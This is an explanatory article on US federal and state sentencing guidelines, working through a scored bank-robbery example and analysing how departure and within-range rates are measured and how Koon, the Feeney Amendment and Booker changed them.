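# Judges' departures from sentencing guidelines, and what they show about following scored recommendations

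## How a sentencing guideline turns a case into a recommended sentence

Sentencing guidelines are published rules that turn the facts of a crime and the offender's criminal record into a recommended punishment. The recommendation is usually a span of months in prison, called the guideline range. Federal courts in the United States use guidelines, as do fourteen states and the District of Columbia, according to *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019). A judge has the recommendation before choosing a sentence, and any sentence outside it is a departure.

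Commissions have counted those choices since the early 1980s. The federal count for fiscal year 2025 alone covers 66,662 cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction to the 2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. The record is unusual because it holds decades of real decisions that professionals made after receiving a scored recommendation.

### Why legislatures wanted a scale

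For much of the twentieth century, an American trial judge could choose almost any sentence between the statute's minimum and maximum. This discretion was meant to serve rehabilitation. The judge fitted the sentence to the person, and a parole board later decided when the person had reformed enough to leave. Appeal courts seldom reviewed the sentence. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, describes how faith in rehabilitation gave way in the 1970s under criticism from two sides. Some critics thought judges and parole boards endangered the public with lenient sentences. Others, among them the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, thought unchecked discretion allowed racial discrimination.

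The best-known complaint came from Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, who wrote in 1973 that the power judges held over sentences was "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to live by law. He wanted an independent commission to take over much of that power.

A year later the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, reported a study in which judges in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) chose sentences for the same defendants from identical files. For one defendant, one judge chose three years and another chose twenty. In a similar 1977 study, 47 Virginia judges generally agreed on the verdict but differed widely on the punishment. Both studies used written cases, and judges might sentence differently with the defendant in front of them. The gap between three and twenty years was also an extreme example. But every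 judge had read the same file, so differences in the cases could not explain the gap.

In 1980, Minnesota became the first state to put a commission's sentencing grid into force. The grid had the severity of the offense along one side and the criminal record along the other. Congress followed with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished federal parole and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch. At least three of the Commission's seven voting members must be federal judges, and no more than four may belong to the same political party. Its guidelines apply to federal crimes committed since November 1987.

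Congress wanted people with similar records who had committed similar crimes to receive similar sentences, with enough flexibility for unusual cases. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2005), the most important instruction in the statute was to create categories of offense and of offender. The Commission's example of an offense category is a bank robbery, committed with a gun, in which the robber took $2,500.

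### A bank robbery, scored

In a case roughly like that one, a man walks into a bank, lifts his jacket to show the teller a pistol, and leaves with a few thousand dollars. He admits the crime and tells the prosecutor early on that he will plead guilty. Some years earlier, another judge had sent him to prison for two years.

The first step is to find the robber's offense level, a number from 1 to 43. Every type of crime has a base offense level. An overview from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) gives 4 for trespass, 20 for robbery and 32 for kidnapping. Facts about the particular crime then add levels. The robbery section in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011) adds two if the money belonged to a bank and five if the robber brandished a gun, and both increases still apply. The final adjustments can apply to any crime. For example, obstructing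 justice adds two levels, and playing only a minimal part subtracts four. Our robber gets two levels off for accepting responsibility. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, a third comes off for an early plea if the level is above 15 and the prosecutor asks for the reduction.

| Fact | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery (base offense level) | 20 | 20 |
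| The money belonged to a bank | +2 | 22 |
| He brandished a gun | +5 | 27 |
| He accepted responsibility | −2 | 25 |
| He pleaded early, and the prosecutor asked for the reduction | −1 | 24 |

His criminal record is scored separately. An earlier prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds three criminal history points, and a shorter one of at least sixty days adds two. He has three points, and two or three points put a person in criminal history category II on a scale from I to VI.

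The two numbers identify a box in the Sentencing Table, a grid of 43 rows and six columns. Row 24, column II gives a range of 57–71 months in both the 2025 Manual and the table that took effect on November 1, 2026, which is printed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The box also determines which types of sentence the guidelines recommend. Probation is available in the lowest boxes, where the range starts at zero, and with conditions such as home detention in the boxes just above. For a range of 57–71 months, the guidelines recommend only prison.

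Small facts change the result a good deal. The robber's range would be 51–63 months with no record and 100–125 with the worst record. If he had pointed the pistol at the teller, the gun would have added six levels instead of five, for a range of 63–78 months. The six-level rule for pointing a gun is new. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025), a lawyer's summary of that year's changes, explains that some courts had scored pointing a gun as brandishing and others as a more serious use. Some had also added two levels for restraining the victim. The same act could therefore add anywhere from five to eight levels, depending on how the court scored it.

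Each level raises the bottom of the range by a little over 10 percent in this part of the grid, rather than by a fixed number of months. Without the gun, our robber would be at level 19, with a range of 33–41 months, so the five levels for brandishing add two years to the bottom. Adding five levels to a level 29 case in the same column raises the bottom from 97 months to 168, an increase of nearly six years.

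Congress also limited the width of each range. The top may exceed the bottom by 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater, except that a range starting at thirty years may run to life. A range that starts at 57 months ends at 71, because 57 plus a quarter is 71.25. When the bottom is below 24 months, the six-month limit applies, so the low ranges are 0–6 or 18–24, for example. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so a dispute over one level can change the recommended range without putting the sentence outside it. Level 23 in the robber's column is 51–63 months, and a sentence of 60 months falls inside the range whether the judge settles on level 23 or level 24.

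A prosecutor may also charge the gun as a separate crime, which carries a mandatory minimum, a sentence set by Congress that the guidelines cannot lower. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Robbery Offenses* (2026) puts the minimum for brandishing at seven years, which the judge must add to the sentence for the robbery. The five levels for the gun are then removed from the score so that it does not count twice. The robbery alone comes to 33–41 months, and the total to 117–125 months, about twice the original range for the same conduct.

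### Who does the arithmetic, and what the judge writes

The judge starts from a guideline calculation proposed by a federal probation officer, who works for the court and for neither side. The officer investigates the case and writes a presentence report, which sets out the offense, the person's history and the proposed calculation. Under Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the defendant and the lawyers on both sides get this report at least 35 days before sentencing and have 14 days to object. At least a week before the hearing, the officer sends the judge a final version with any unresolved objections listed. The officer may also recommend a sentence, and some courts keep that recommendation from the parties.

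The judge rules on any unresolved objections and sets the range, and is not bound by what the parties agree on. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie P. Roberts* (2001), the probation office had proposed five extra levels for possessing a firearm during a robbery. Both Roberts and the government objected in writing, but the trial judge imposed the five levels anyway. A judge therefore decides the range before choosing whether to follow it, unlike a person who receives a finished score from somebody else's system. A judge who dislikes a recommendation can sometimes change it at this stage by finding the facts differently, and then sentence inside the new range.

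Once the range is set, the judge applies the general sentencing statute, section 3553(a) of title 18 of the federal code. It lists the factors to weigh and requires a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. The judge must explain every sentence in open court. Going outside the range takes more work because the judge must also give the specific reason in writing, on a form called the Statement of Reasons. A judge who stays inside the range must explain the exact point chosen only if the range is more than 24 months wide.

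Within 30 days of the judgment, the court must send the Commission the judgment, the Statement of Reasons, the presentence report, the charging document and any plea agreement. Commission staff read these and code each case into a database, which the Commission has offered for download since 2012. Researchers can compare each sentence with the range the court adopted and the reasons the judge gave. They have only the probation officer's and the judge's version of the facts of the crime.

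### Guidelines that bind and guidelines that advise

The same grid can have very different legal force. A judge must follow presumptive guidelines unless legally sufficient reasons justify another sentence, and a party can appeal the choice. A judge must consider advisory guidelines but may choose a different sentence, and may disregard voluntary guidelines. The federal guidelines were presumptive from 1987 and have been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. People usually call the earlier federal guidelines "mandatory", but judges could always depart from them for an unusual circumstance.

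Edwards and colleagues sort the states into only two groups. They list Arkansas, Delaware, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia as voluntary, along with the District of Columbia, and Kansas, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Washington as presumptive. Alabama has both kinds. Even under its voluntary guidelines, the law from 2006 required judges to complete a worksheet for certain felonies, and so to see the recommended sentence, but they could ignore the recommendation without penalty and generally without any appeal. In 2013 the legislature made the recommendations presumptive for many nonviolent offenses, so judges needed an aggravating or mitigating circumstance to depart from them. Other offenses had no worksheet, so an Alabama judge in 2014 could sentence one person under a presumptive guideline, another under a voluntary one, and a third with no guideline.

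The federal system distinguishes two ways of leaving the range. A guideline departure rests on a ground provided in the Manual. A variance rests on the general sentencing statute, and judges have been able to use it only since *Booker*. Suppose our robber gets 48 months, nine months below the bottom of the range. If he gets it because he helped convict an accomplice and the prosecutor asked the court to reward this, the sentence is a guideline departure. If the judge concludes from his age and history that 48 months is enough, it is a variance. The older statistics use this distinction, though it has mattered less since November 2025, when Amendment 836 deleted nearly all the departure provisions from the Manual.

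A guideline of this kind, whether binding or advisory, is a fixed and public list of points. The Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* calls the federal version "essentially a scorecard system". Commissioners chose its weights, and they studied past sentences when they set the first ones. A learned model instead gets its weights by fitting data, often in ways that its users cannot inspect. The federal Guidelines Manual prints every number, so two people who agree on the facts and on how the rules apply to them will reach the same range by hand. The range does not predict what the defendant will do next.

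The Commission changes the points through a slow, public process. It publishes its proposals, takes public comment and generally sends the amendments to Congress by May 1. Unless Congress blocks them, they take effect on the date the Commission has set, usually November 1. In the 2026 round, the Commission checked how often courts had used each of the 298 offense-specific facts that can add or subtract levels. It deleted 26 that courts had not applied in any case in five years, some of which dated from the first Manual in 1987.

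## How departures are counted and what the count hides

The usual measure of how closely federal judges follow the guidelines is the within-range rate, the share of sentences that fall inside the guideline range. It has moved a good deal over ten years, although the guidelines were advisory throughout. The rate fell by more than seven points between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021, and rose by almost ten between 2022 and 2025. (A federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.)

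| Fiscal year | Within range |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 48.6% |
| 2017 | 49.1% |
| 2018 | 51.0% |
| 2019 | 51.4% |
| 2020 | 50.4% |
| 2021 | 42.8% |
| 2022 | 41.9% |
| 2023 | 42.4% |
| 2024 | 45.7% |
| 2025 | 51.5% |

These rates come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, which also has a full breakdown for 2025. Commission staff could compare the sentence with the range in 66,036 of that year's 66,662 cases.

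| Sentence in fiscal 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below, for cooperation, at the prosecutor's request | 5,423 | 8.2% |
| Below, under a fast-track program | 4,012 | 6.1% |
| Below, other guideline departure that the prosecutor sought or accepted | 863 | 1.3% |
| Below, variance that the prosecutor sought or accepted | 6,338 | 9.6% |
| Below, guideline departure without the prosecutor's support | 933 | 1.4% |
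| Below, variance without the prosecutor's support | 11,349 | 17.2% |
| Above, guideline departure | 249 | 0.4% |
| Above, variance | 2,890 | 4.4% |

Cooperation here means what the Manual calls substantial assistance, such as helping to convict an accomplice. Fast-track programs, which the Attorney General authorizes district by district, offer a sentence reduction for a quick guilty plea. About four in five people who received this reduction in 2025 were in immigration cases.

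Prosecutors asked for or agreed to 16,636 of the below-range sentences, a quarter of all sentences that year. Whether these should count against the guidelines depends on the question being asked. Judges sentenced within the range in 51.5 percent of cases. The Commission also publishes a figure of 68.8 percent for sentences "under the Guidelines Manual", which adds every guideline departure because the Manual authorizes them. Adding the below-range sentences that prosecutors supported to the within-range ones instead gives 76.6 percent. In the other 23.4 percent, the judge either went above the range or went below it without the prosecutor's support. That 23.4 percent is probably a better measure of how often judges overrule a recommendation than the 48.5 percent of sentences outside the range, though a judge who grants a prosecutor's request is still making a choice.

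All of these figures depend on the range that the court adopted. If the judge finds that our bank robber never had the pistol, his range drops from 57–71 months to 33–41, and a 36-month sentence counts as within range. If the judge instead accepts that he had the pistol and then varies downward to 36 months, the sentence counts as a departure.

### Why the rate rose after 2022

It is tempting to read the rise from 41.9 to 51.5 percent as judges coming back to the guidelines. Most of it has other causes, which appear once the cases are sorted by crime. The overall rate is a weighted average:

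overall rate = (share of cases × within-range rate) for crime 1 + (share of cases × within-range rate) for crime 2 + …

The within-range rate can therefore rise without any judge changing behaviour, if crimes with high within-range rates make up more of the caseload. In 2025, immigration accounted for 24,927 of the 66,036 cases, and 69.8 percent of immigration sentences were within range, compared with 40.3 percent for all other crimes together. Immigration thus contributed 26.4 percentage points to the national rate, and all other federal crimes combined contributed 25.1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range by Type of Crime* gives the 2022 figures.

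| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, share of cases | 27.5% | 37.7% |
| Immigration, within range | 53.0% | 69.8% |
| All other crimes, within range | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| All cases, within range | 41.9% | 51.5% |

The Commission sorts cases into thirty types of crime, and the rise can be split exactly between caseload and sentencing. For each type, the change in its share of cases times its average within-range rate over the two years gives the caseload part. The change in its within-range rate times its average share gives the sentencing part. Added up over the thirty types, the national rise of 9.54 points consists of:

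- 3.16 points from the changed mix of crimes,
- 5.48 points from the higher within-range rate in immigration cases,
- 0.90 points from the within-range rates of the other twenty-nine types.

Averaging the 2022 and 2025 rates is a convention. The part of the rise attributed to caseload would be 2.3 points using the 2022 rates alone and 4.0 using the 2025 rates alone. Either way, very little of the rise came from judges in ordinary drug, gun or fraud cases. The within-range rate rose from 27.4 to 29.0 percent in drug trafficking and from 42.0 to 42.4 percent in fraud and theft, and fell from 51.1 to 50.0 percent in firearms cases.

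The largest part, the higher rate in immigration cases, seems to come mainly from a drop in fast-track departures rather than from growing deference to the guidelines. The rate rose by 16.8 points while the share of immigration cases with a fast-track departure fell by 14.9 points, from 28.0 to 13.1 percent. The number of these departures fell from 4,933 to 3,263 even as immigration cases grew by more than 7,000. Under the rule then in force, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission set it out, a judge could grant a fast-track departure only if the prosecutor asked for it. The national tables don't show whether prosecutors made fewer offers or the new cases came from districts without a program, but neither explanation involves the judge's view of the guidelines. Variances, which judges can grant on their own, became slightly more common in immigration cases, rising from 12.6 to 14.2 percent.

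The same thing happened outside immigration. Variances, the main way judges leave the range, rose from 39.6 to 41.4 percent of non-immigration cases between 2022 and 2025. The within-range rate for those cases still rose because cooperation departures, fast-track departures and other guideline departures all became rarer.

A miscellaneous group of mostly minor offenses slightly inflates even the 40.3 percent figure for the other crimes. The group grew from 703 cases to 1,551, and 97.9 percent of its sentences in 2025 were within range. It added 1.3 points to the national rate. Without it and immigration, the rate rose only from 36.9 to 38.1 percent. For 3,954 of the 2025 cases, the Commission could compare the sentence with the range but had no record of which guideline the court had applied. Of those sentences, 86 percent were within range, compared with 49 percent of the rest.

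A shift in caseload can distort average sentences too. The average federal sentence fell from 52 months in fiscal 2024 to 49 in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, according to *New USSC Data Shows Increase in Immigration Cases, Decrease in Drug Cases*, a note for federal defenders. Average sentences for drug crimes and fraud rose over the same period, but the overall average fell because there were more immigration cases, which usually bring short sentences.

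### The relabelling of November 2025

The next year's figures have a further problem, because the Commission changed what counts as a departure. Until November 2025, judges following the Manual calculated the range, considered the departures the Manual provided for, and then weighed the factors in the general sentencing statute. Amendment 836 removed the middle step. According to the Commission's *Amendment 836*, departures had been declining for years as judges relied on variances instead. The Supreme Court had added to the trend in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008), when it held that judges need not give the parties the advance notice of a variance that the rules require for a departure. By 2025, when judges went below the range without the prosecutor's support, they used variances about twelve times as often as guideline departures.

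The Commission expected the change to be "outcome neutral". A judge who would once have departed because of, say, a defendant's mental condition can now vary for the same reason and give the same sentence. For most departures, then, the amendment changed only the label, and the sentence is still outside the range.

The fast-track discount used to take the sentence below the guideline range, but now it lowers the range itself. The Commission moved the provision into the chapter on adjustments, and a court "may decrease" the offense level under it, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025).

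Suppose a man is convicted of returning to the country unlawfully, at offense level 12 and in criminal history category III. His range in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) is 15–21 months. The prosecutor asks for a four-level fast-track discount, the most the old rule allowed, and the judge agrees and sentences him to eight months. Before November 2025, this counted as a departure of seven months below the range. Now the same discount lowers his offense level to 8 and his range to 6–12 months, so his sentence counts as within range, even though he serves the same time and the prosecutor and judge have made the same decisions.

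The effect shows up in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026), which has preliminary figures for October 2025 to March 2026. The within-range rate jumped to 59.1 percent, or 19,136 of 32,390 cases. Fast-track cases account for 1,625 of these, or 5.0 percentage points. Leaving them out of the within-range count gives 54.1 percent, which is close to what the old method would have produced. The two figures would not match exactly because neighbouring ranges overlap, so a sentence with a small discount can fall inside both the old range and the new one.

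Outside immigration, the rate for the half-year was 43.0 percent (8,245 of 19,195 cases). In immigration cases it was 82.5 percent, up from 69.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The quarterly tables do not divide the 1,625 fast-track cases by crime. If all of them were immigration cases, the immigration rate without them would be 70.2 percent, which is the lowest it could be and almost the same as the year before. Some were probably drug cases, since drug defendants also receive the discount. If so, relabelling would explain slightly less of the increase in immigration cases and part of the small increase elsewhere.

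Some fast-track cases still fell outside the range. Of the 2,453 people who received the adjustment, 780 got a sentence below the lowered range, 27 more received credit for cooperation, and another 21 got a sentence above that range. The new method is more informative here than the old one, which would have counted most of the 780 as ordinary fast-track departures without showing whether the judge went further than the program's discount.

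The fiscal 2026 figures do not continue the earlier series, because the Commission now sorts sentences into four groups (within range, above range, substantial assistance and below range) and no longer separates departures from variances. In 2018 it also began to assign each case to a type of crime by the guideline the court applied, so comparisons by crime with quarterly reports from before that change are risky too.

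### How far outside, and outside what

The within-range rate has only two values for each case, in or out. If our robber gets 56 months, one month below his range, he counts as a departure exactly as he would with probation. The Commission therefore also measures distance. For a sentence below the range, it takes the gap from the bottom of the range, and for one above, the gap from the top. These were the typical cuts in fiscal 2025:

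| Below-range sentence | Median cut | Median cut as a share of the range's bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 37 months | 50.0% |
| Fast-track | 6 months | 47.4% |
| Other guideline departure | 16 months | 40.0% |
| Variance | 17 months | 33.3% |

Prosecutors had requested the deepest cuts, which went to people who had cooperated. The 2026 report allows a cleaner comparison by separating the remaining below-range sentences by whether the prosecutor sought them. The median cut was 22 months when the prosecutor sought a lower sentence and 13 months when the prosecutor did not. Judges acting without the prosecutor's support usually stayed fairly close to the range. In 2025 the median downward variance for robbery was 21 months, or 21.5 percent. A cut of that percentage would reduce our robber's 57 months to about 45.

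When the Commission measures how far sentences fall from the guideline range, it leaves out cases whose range starts at zero, because no sentence can be below zero, and cases whose range starts at life. It also records any sentence above 470 months, including life, as 470 months.

Another measure is the gap between the average sentence and the average guideline minimum, which includes cases both inside and outside the range. The Sentencing Project (2026), an advocacy group, used this measure in its comments on methamphetamine to the Commission. For mixtures containing the drug, courts imposed an average of 83 months, while the average guideline minimum was 116 months. The group called this "clear feedback from the judiciary" that guideline sentences are too long.

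The average gap between the guideline minimum and the sentence combines cuts that judges made on their own initiative with cuts that prosecutors requested, so it overstates judges' disagreement with the guideline. In the six months to March 2026, 38.8 percent of all drug trafficking sentences were below the range with a government request, and another 27.2 percent were below it without one. Judges' disagreement very likely explains part of the gap, but much of it comes from reductions that the government supports in return for cooperation and quick pleas. The measured gap will also be smaller after Amendment 836, because a fast-track discount now lowers the guideline minimum as well as the sentence.

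The width of the range affects all of these measures. The limit that Congress set, 25 percent or six months, makes ranges narrow for long sentences and wide for short ones, relative to the length of the sentence. A judge who thinks our robber's 57 months should be cut by a quarter would be well outside the range. But in a range of 6–12 months the top is double the bottom, and in a range of 0–6 months a judge can give either probation or six months in prison and stay within the range.

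The within-range rate makes judges appear to follow the guidelines more closely for crimes with short sentences. In the first half of fiscal 2026, the median sentence was four months for immigration and 70 months for drug trafficking. Judges may well disagree with the immigration guideline as often as with the drug guideline and still be counted as following it much more often. In the miscellaneous group, where 98 percent of sentences were within range, the median sentence was zero months.

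Coding decisions matter most for short guideline ranges. When a court sentences someone to "time served", Commission staff calculate the length from the dates in custody. If the dates are unclear, they enter one day, which is within a range of 0–6 months but below a range of 1–7 months.

Mandatory minimums also affect the rate, since they can take the decision away from the judge. Suppose the guideline range is 97–121 months and the statute sets a floor of 120. The judge normally cannot go below 120 unless the prosecutor asks for it or a narrow statutory exception applies. A 120-month sentence is within the range, so it counts as following the guidelines, whatever the judge thought of them.

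The within-range rate for aggravated identity theft doesn't show whether judges agree with the two-year sentence, because the statute fixes that sentence and the guideline repeats the statute. Over fiscal 2022, fiscal 2025 and the first half of fiscal 2026, courts sentenced 163 people for that crime and no other. Of these, 147 (90 percent) got a within-range sentence, and the other 16 got less for cooperating.

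### Agreement and deference

Even a count with none of these faults would not show what the judge would have done without the recommendation, which matters most for assessing its influence.

Suppose three judges sentence our robber, whose range is 57–71 months. Judge A gives 60 months and would have done so without the guidelines. Judge B would have chosen 48 months, but gives 57 because she is reluctant to go below the recommended minimum. Judge C would have chosen 30 months, but gives 48 because 30 looks extreme beside a range that starts at 57. The first two sentences are within range, and the third is a downward variance. Judge A therefore appears in the data as following the guidelines, which had no effect on the sentence, while Judge C appears as departing from them, although they added 18 months.

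The within-range rate combines judges who agree with the range anyway and judges who move into it because it is there. In fiscal 2025 the rate was 51.5 percent. Nobody observes the two groups separately, so the share who moved could be anything from almost nothing to the full 51.5 percent. Some judges who depart have also moved part of the way toward the range, as Judge C did, so the departure rate does not measure the guidelines' failure to influence judges.

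The Commission's original introduction of 1987 predicted that judges would not depart very often, despite their legal freedom to do so, because the guidelines already took account of the facts that had affected past sentences. The Commission had studied those facts in data from 10,000 presentence investigations. On that argument, a judge who never opened the Manual and sentenced as judges had before the guidelines would often end up inside the range. The argument is weaker for crimes where the Commission did not follow past sentences closely.

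The position of sentences within the range hints at some deference. Of the within-range sentences that the Commission could place in 2025, 31.4 percent were exactly at the bottom of the range and 12.9 percent exactly at the top. In drug trafficking, 57.4 percent were exactly at the bottom. Judges who ignored the range would have little reason to choose its lowest number so often, and the pattern is what one would expect if many judges, like Judge B, wanted to go lower but stopped at the bottom. But in drug cases the bottom of the range may also be a mandatory minimum, which would leave the judge no choice. Some guideline minimums are also round numbers, such as 120 months, that a judge might pick anyway.

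Sentencing records do not show whether a judge who sentenced within the range would have chosen the same sentence without seeing it. Judges cited 99,724 reasons for the 17,687 downward variances in 2025, most often the defendant's history and characteristics, but they usually give no written reasons for within-range sentences. Two judges who had different sentences in mind before seeing the range, and then both sentenced within it, would send the Commission nearly the same file, with no record of their initial views.

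## How appeal rules and Booker changed federal departure rates

Between 1996 and 2007, the Supreme Court and Congress changed several times how freely judges could leave the guideline range and how closely appeal courts would review their sentences, while the sentencing grid stayed much the same. If judges stayed within the range mainly because the law required it, the within-range rate should have changed sharply each time. The Commission's files show only one clear jump, in January 2005, when *United States v. Booker* made the guidelines advisory.

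| Period | Legal force of the range | Within range |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1991 | Binding | 80.6% |
| Fiscal 2001 | Binding, with deferential review of departures since *Koon* (1996) | 63.9% |
| Fiscal 2003 to January 11, 2005 | Binding, with strict review of departures from April 2003 | 69.4–72.2% |
| January 12, 2005 to January 11, 2006 | Advisory after *Booker* | 62.2% |
| December 10, 2007 to September 2008 | Advisory, with deferential review after *Gall* | 59.2% |
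| Fiscal 2011 | Same | 52.0% |

The figures come from several Commission datasets that leave out slightly different cases, so a difference of a point between rows means little.

### The slide under binding guidelines

The guidelines covered only crimes committed since November 1987, so they reached the courts slowly. Their full effect emerged between 1987 and 1991, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. In fiscal 1991 judges sentenced within the range in 80.6 percent of cases. By the Commission's count, the rate then gradually fell to 63.9 percent in fiscal 2001. This 16.7-point drop was nearly twice the one that came with *Booker*, and it happened while the guidelines were binding.

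Judges were responsible for only part of the growth in departures. Up to the mid-1990s, the main growth was in cooperation departures, which need a motion from the prosecutor. Departures on other grounds then became the main source of growth, but prosecutors wanted many of these too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission later reviewed the fiscal 2001 files and found that about 40 percent of the other downward departures cited some benefit to the government, such as an early plea. In some districts along the Mexican border, prosecutors were already running informal fast-track programs, and the Commission's statistics counted the resulting sentences as ordinary departures by the judge. These corrections appear in the Commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker* (2012).

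While the guidelines were binding, the U.S. Sentencing Commission estimated that they explained about 80 percent of the variance in sentences. *Delegating Discretion* (2007), a study of federal trial courts from 1999 to 2003, found that judges who could not depart from the guidelines followed the range but overwhelmingly chose the lowest sentence in it. Where the guidelines allowed a departure, judges departed, and their sentences varied widely. The lowest sentences followed motions by prosecutors.

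If many of these judges were like Judge B, who wanted to go lower but stopped at the minimum, their sentences should have fallen once the law loosened the rules.

### Koon and the appeal courts

*Koon v. United States* loosened the appeal rules in June 1996. The trial judge had sentenced two Los Angeles police officers, convicted over the beating of Rodney King, to 30 months each, below the guideline range of 70–87 months. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, reviewed the departure *de novo*, meaning it decided afresh whether the judge's reasons were good enough. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. It held that a trial judge's decision to depart deserves "substantial deference", so an appeal court should overturn it only for an abuse of discretion, which is much harder to show.

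A judge who departed in July 1996 therefore ran less risk of reversal than one who had departed in May. Yet the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker* (2006) shows only a slight, gradual rise in the quarterly rate of downward departures after *Koon*, and the rate had already been rising for years. An amendment of November 1994 that authorized departures for a combination of circumstances was followed by even less change.

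*Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025), an essay for the Federal Sentencing Reporter, gives *Koon* more weight. The rate of downward departures for reasons other than cooperation doubled from a small base in the years after the decision, and the essay attributes the doubling to the ruling. Both accounts can be right about the numbers, since a rate can double over several years without any break in its trend. The causal claim is weaker, because some of the doubling must have come from fast-track bargains, which the Commission was still counting as judges' departures. A prosecutor who has agreed to a departure has no reason to appeal it.

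The standard of review can affect a sentence only if someone might appeal. After *Koon*, the government rarely appealed downward departures, although it usually won when it did, according to a 2004 law review article by Mark Bailey that the Commission cites. Bailey concluded that *Koon* had little effect on departure rates. That also seems the most likely reading of the quarterly figures, though they would look much the same if hundreds of judges had responded slowly, as they noticed that appeals courts were not reversing departures.

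### The Feeney Amendment

Congress took the rising departure rate as a sign that judges were evading the guidelines. At a Senate hearing in 2000, Strom Thurmond warned that courts would soon sentence more people below the range than within it. In April 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, a law mainly about crimes against children that included a section on sentencing known as the Feeney Amendment, after Representative Tom Feeney.

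The amendment restored *de novo* review of departures. If a departure failed on appeal, the trial judge could no longer freely find new grounds for it. Courts also had to send the Commission their sentencing documents, including the written reasons. Congress ordered the Commission to see that downward departures were "substantially reduced" and barred it from creating new grounds for them for two years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2003) adopted restrictions that October. The same law made departures easier for the government by formalizing prosecutors' fast-track programs.

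The guidelines were binding both before and after the amendment, which changed only how they were enforced. That makes it the clearest test of whether closer supervision keeps judges in the range. The within-range rate rose from 63.9 percent in fiscal 2001 to between 69.4 and 72.2 percent in each of the periods that the U.S. Sentencing Commission charted from fiscal 2003 to just before *Booker*. Judge-initiated cuts, meaning below-range sentences that the prosecutor had not asked for or accepted, fell to about 5 percent of sentences in fiscal 2004, their lowest rate since the early 1990s.

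The amendment probably caused less of this than the dates suggest. Departures had already started to fall in 2002. The new restrictions took effect in stages, and courts could not apply some of them to older crimes because the Constitution forbids increasing a punishment after the fact. Around the same time, the Commission began classifying departures more carefully, and it attributed many to prosecutors that it would previously have attributed to judges. This reclassification cannot have affected the within-range rate, because a below-range sentence is outside the range whoever requested it.

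A comparison of all federal sentences from 1999 to 2004 gives a smaller estimate, that the amendment reduced downward departures by 5 percent. It raised the average prison sentence by about two months, after allowing for the characteristics of the crime and the offender. There was no sign that judges got around the new rules by finding lower offense levels or lighter criminal records.

Fewer departures can't explain most of the two-month rise in the average sentence, which amounts to 200 extra months for every 100 people. Even if the 5 percent drop means five fewer departures in every 100 sentences, those five people would each have had to get 40 more months, and the median judge-initiated cut in that period was 12 months. Judges who still departed made smaller cuts, with the median falling from 40.0 to 35.1 percent of the bottom of the guideline range. Congress and the Commission were also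 raising the ranges in those years, particularly for fraud and sex offenses, and statistical controls may not have removed all of that effect.

### What Booker held

The next change came from a state case, *Blakely v. Washington*. Ralph Blakely had pleaded guilty in Washington State to kidnapping his estranged wife. On the facts he admitted, the state's guidelines allowed at most 53 months, but the judge found that he had acted with deliberate cruelty and gave him 90. The statute allowed up to ten years, but on June 24, 2004, the Supreme Court threw out the sentence because the extra time depended on a fact that no jury had found and Blakely had not admitted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) summarizes the ruling the same way.

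The federal guidelines worked in much the same way, and for the next six months federal judges disagreed about whether they were still valid. Some stopped applying them as before. The Commission later left these months out of its trend analyses because it could no longer assume that courts were using the guidelines uniformly. Yet the within-range rate barely changed in the months after *Blakely*. But many judges postponed sentencings until the law was clearer, so the cases that went ahead may not have been typical.

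The Supreme Court decided *Booker* on January 12, 2005. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine. Given his criminal record, the guideline range was 210–262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

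Five justices held that a binding system of this kind violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. As a remedy, a different group of five made the guidelines advisory, rather than keeping them binding and requiring juries to decide every fact that raised the range. They struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, along with the Feeney Amendment's strict rule for appeals, and told appeal courts to ask whether a sentence was reasonable. Judges could go on finding facts, because a higher range no longer compelled a higher sentence. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion on the remedy, invited Congress to design a better system, but Congress never did.

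Judges must still calculate the guideline range even though it is advisory, because the general sentencing statute lists it among the factors they must consider. By early 2006 every federal appeal court that hears criminal cases had agreed that sentencing begins with this calculation, and the Supreme Court later confirmed it. The judge in our bank robber's case must still decide whether the robber brandished the pistol, and arrive at 57–71 months, before considering whether 36 months would be enough.

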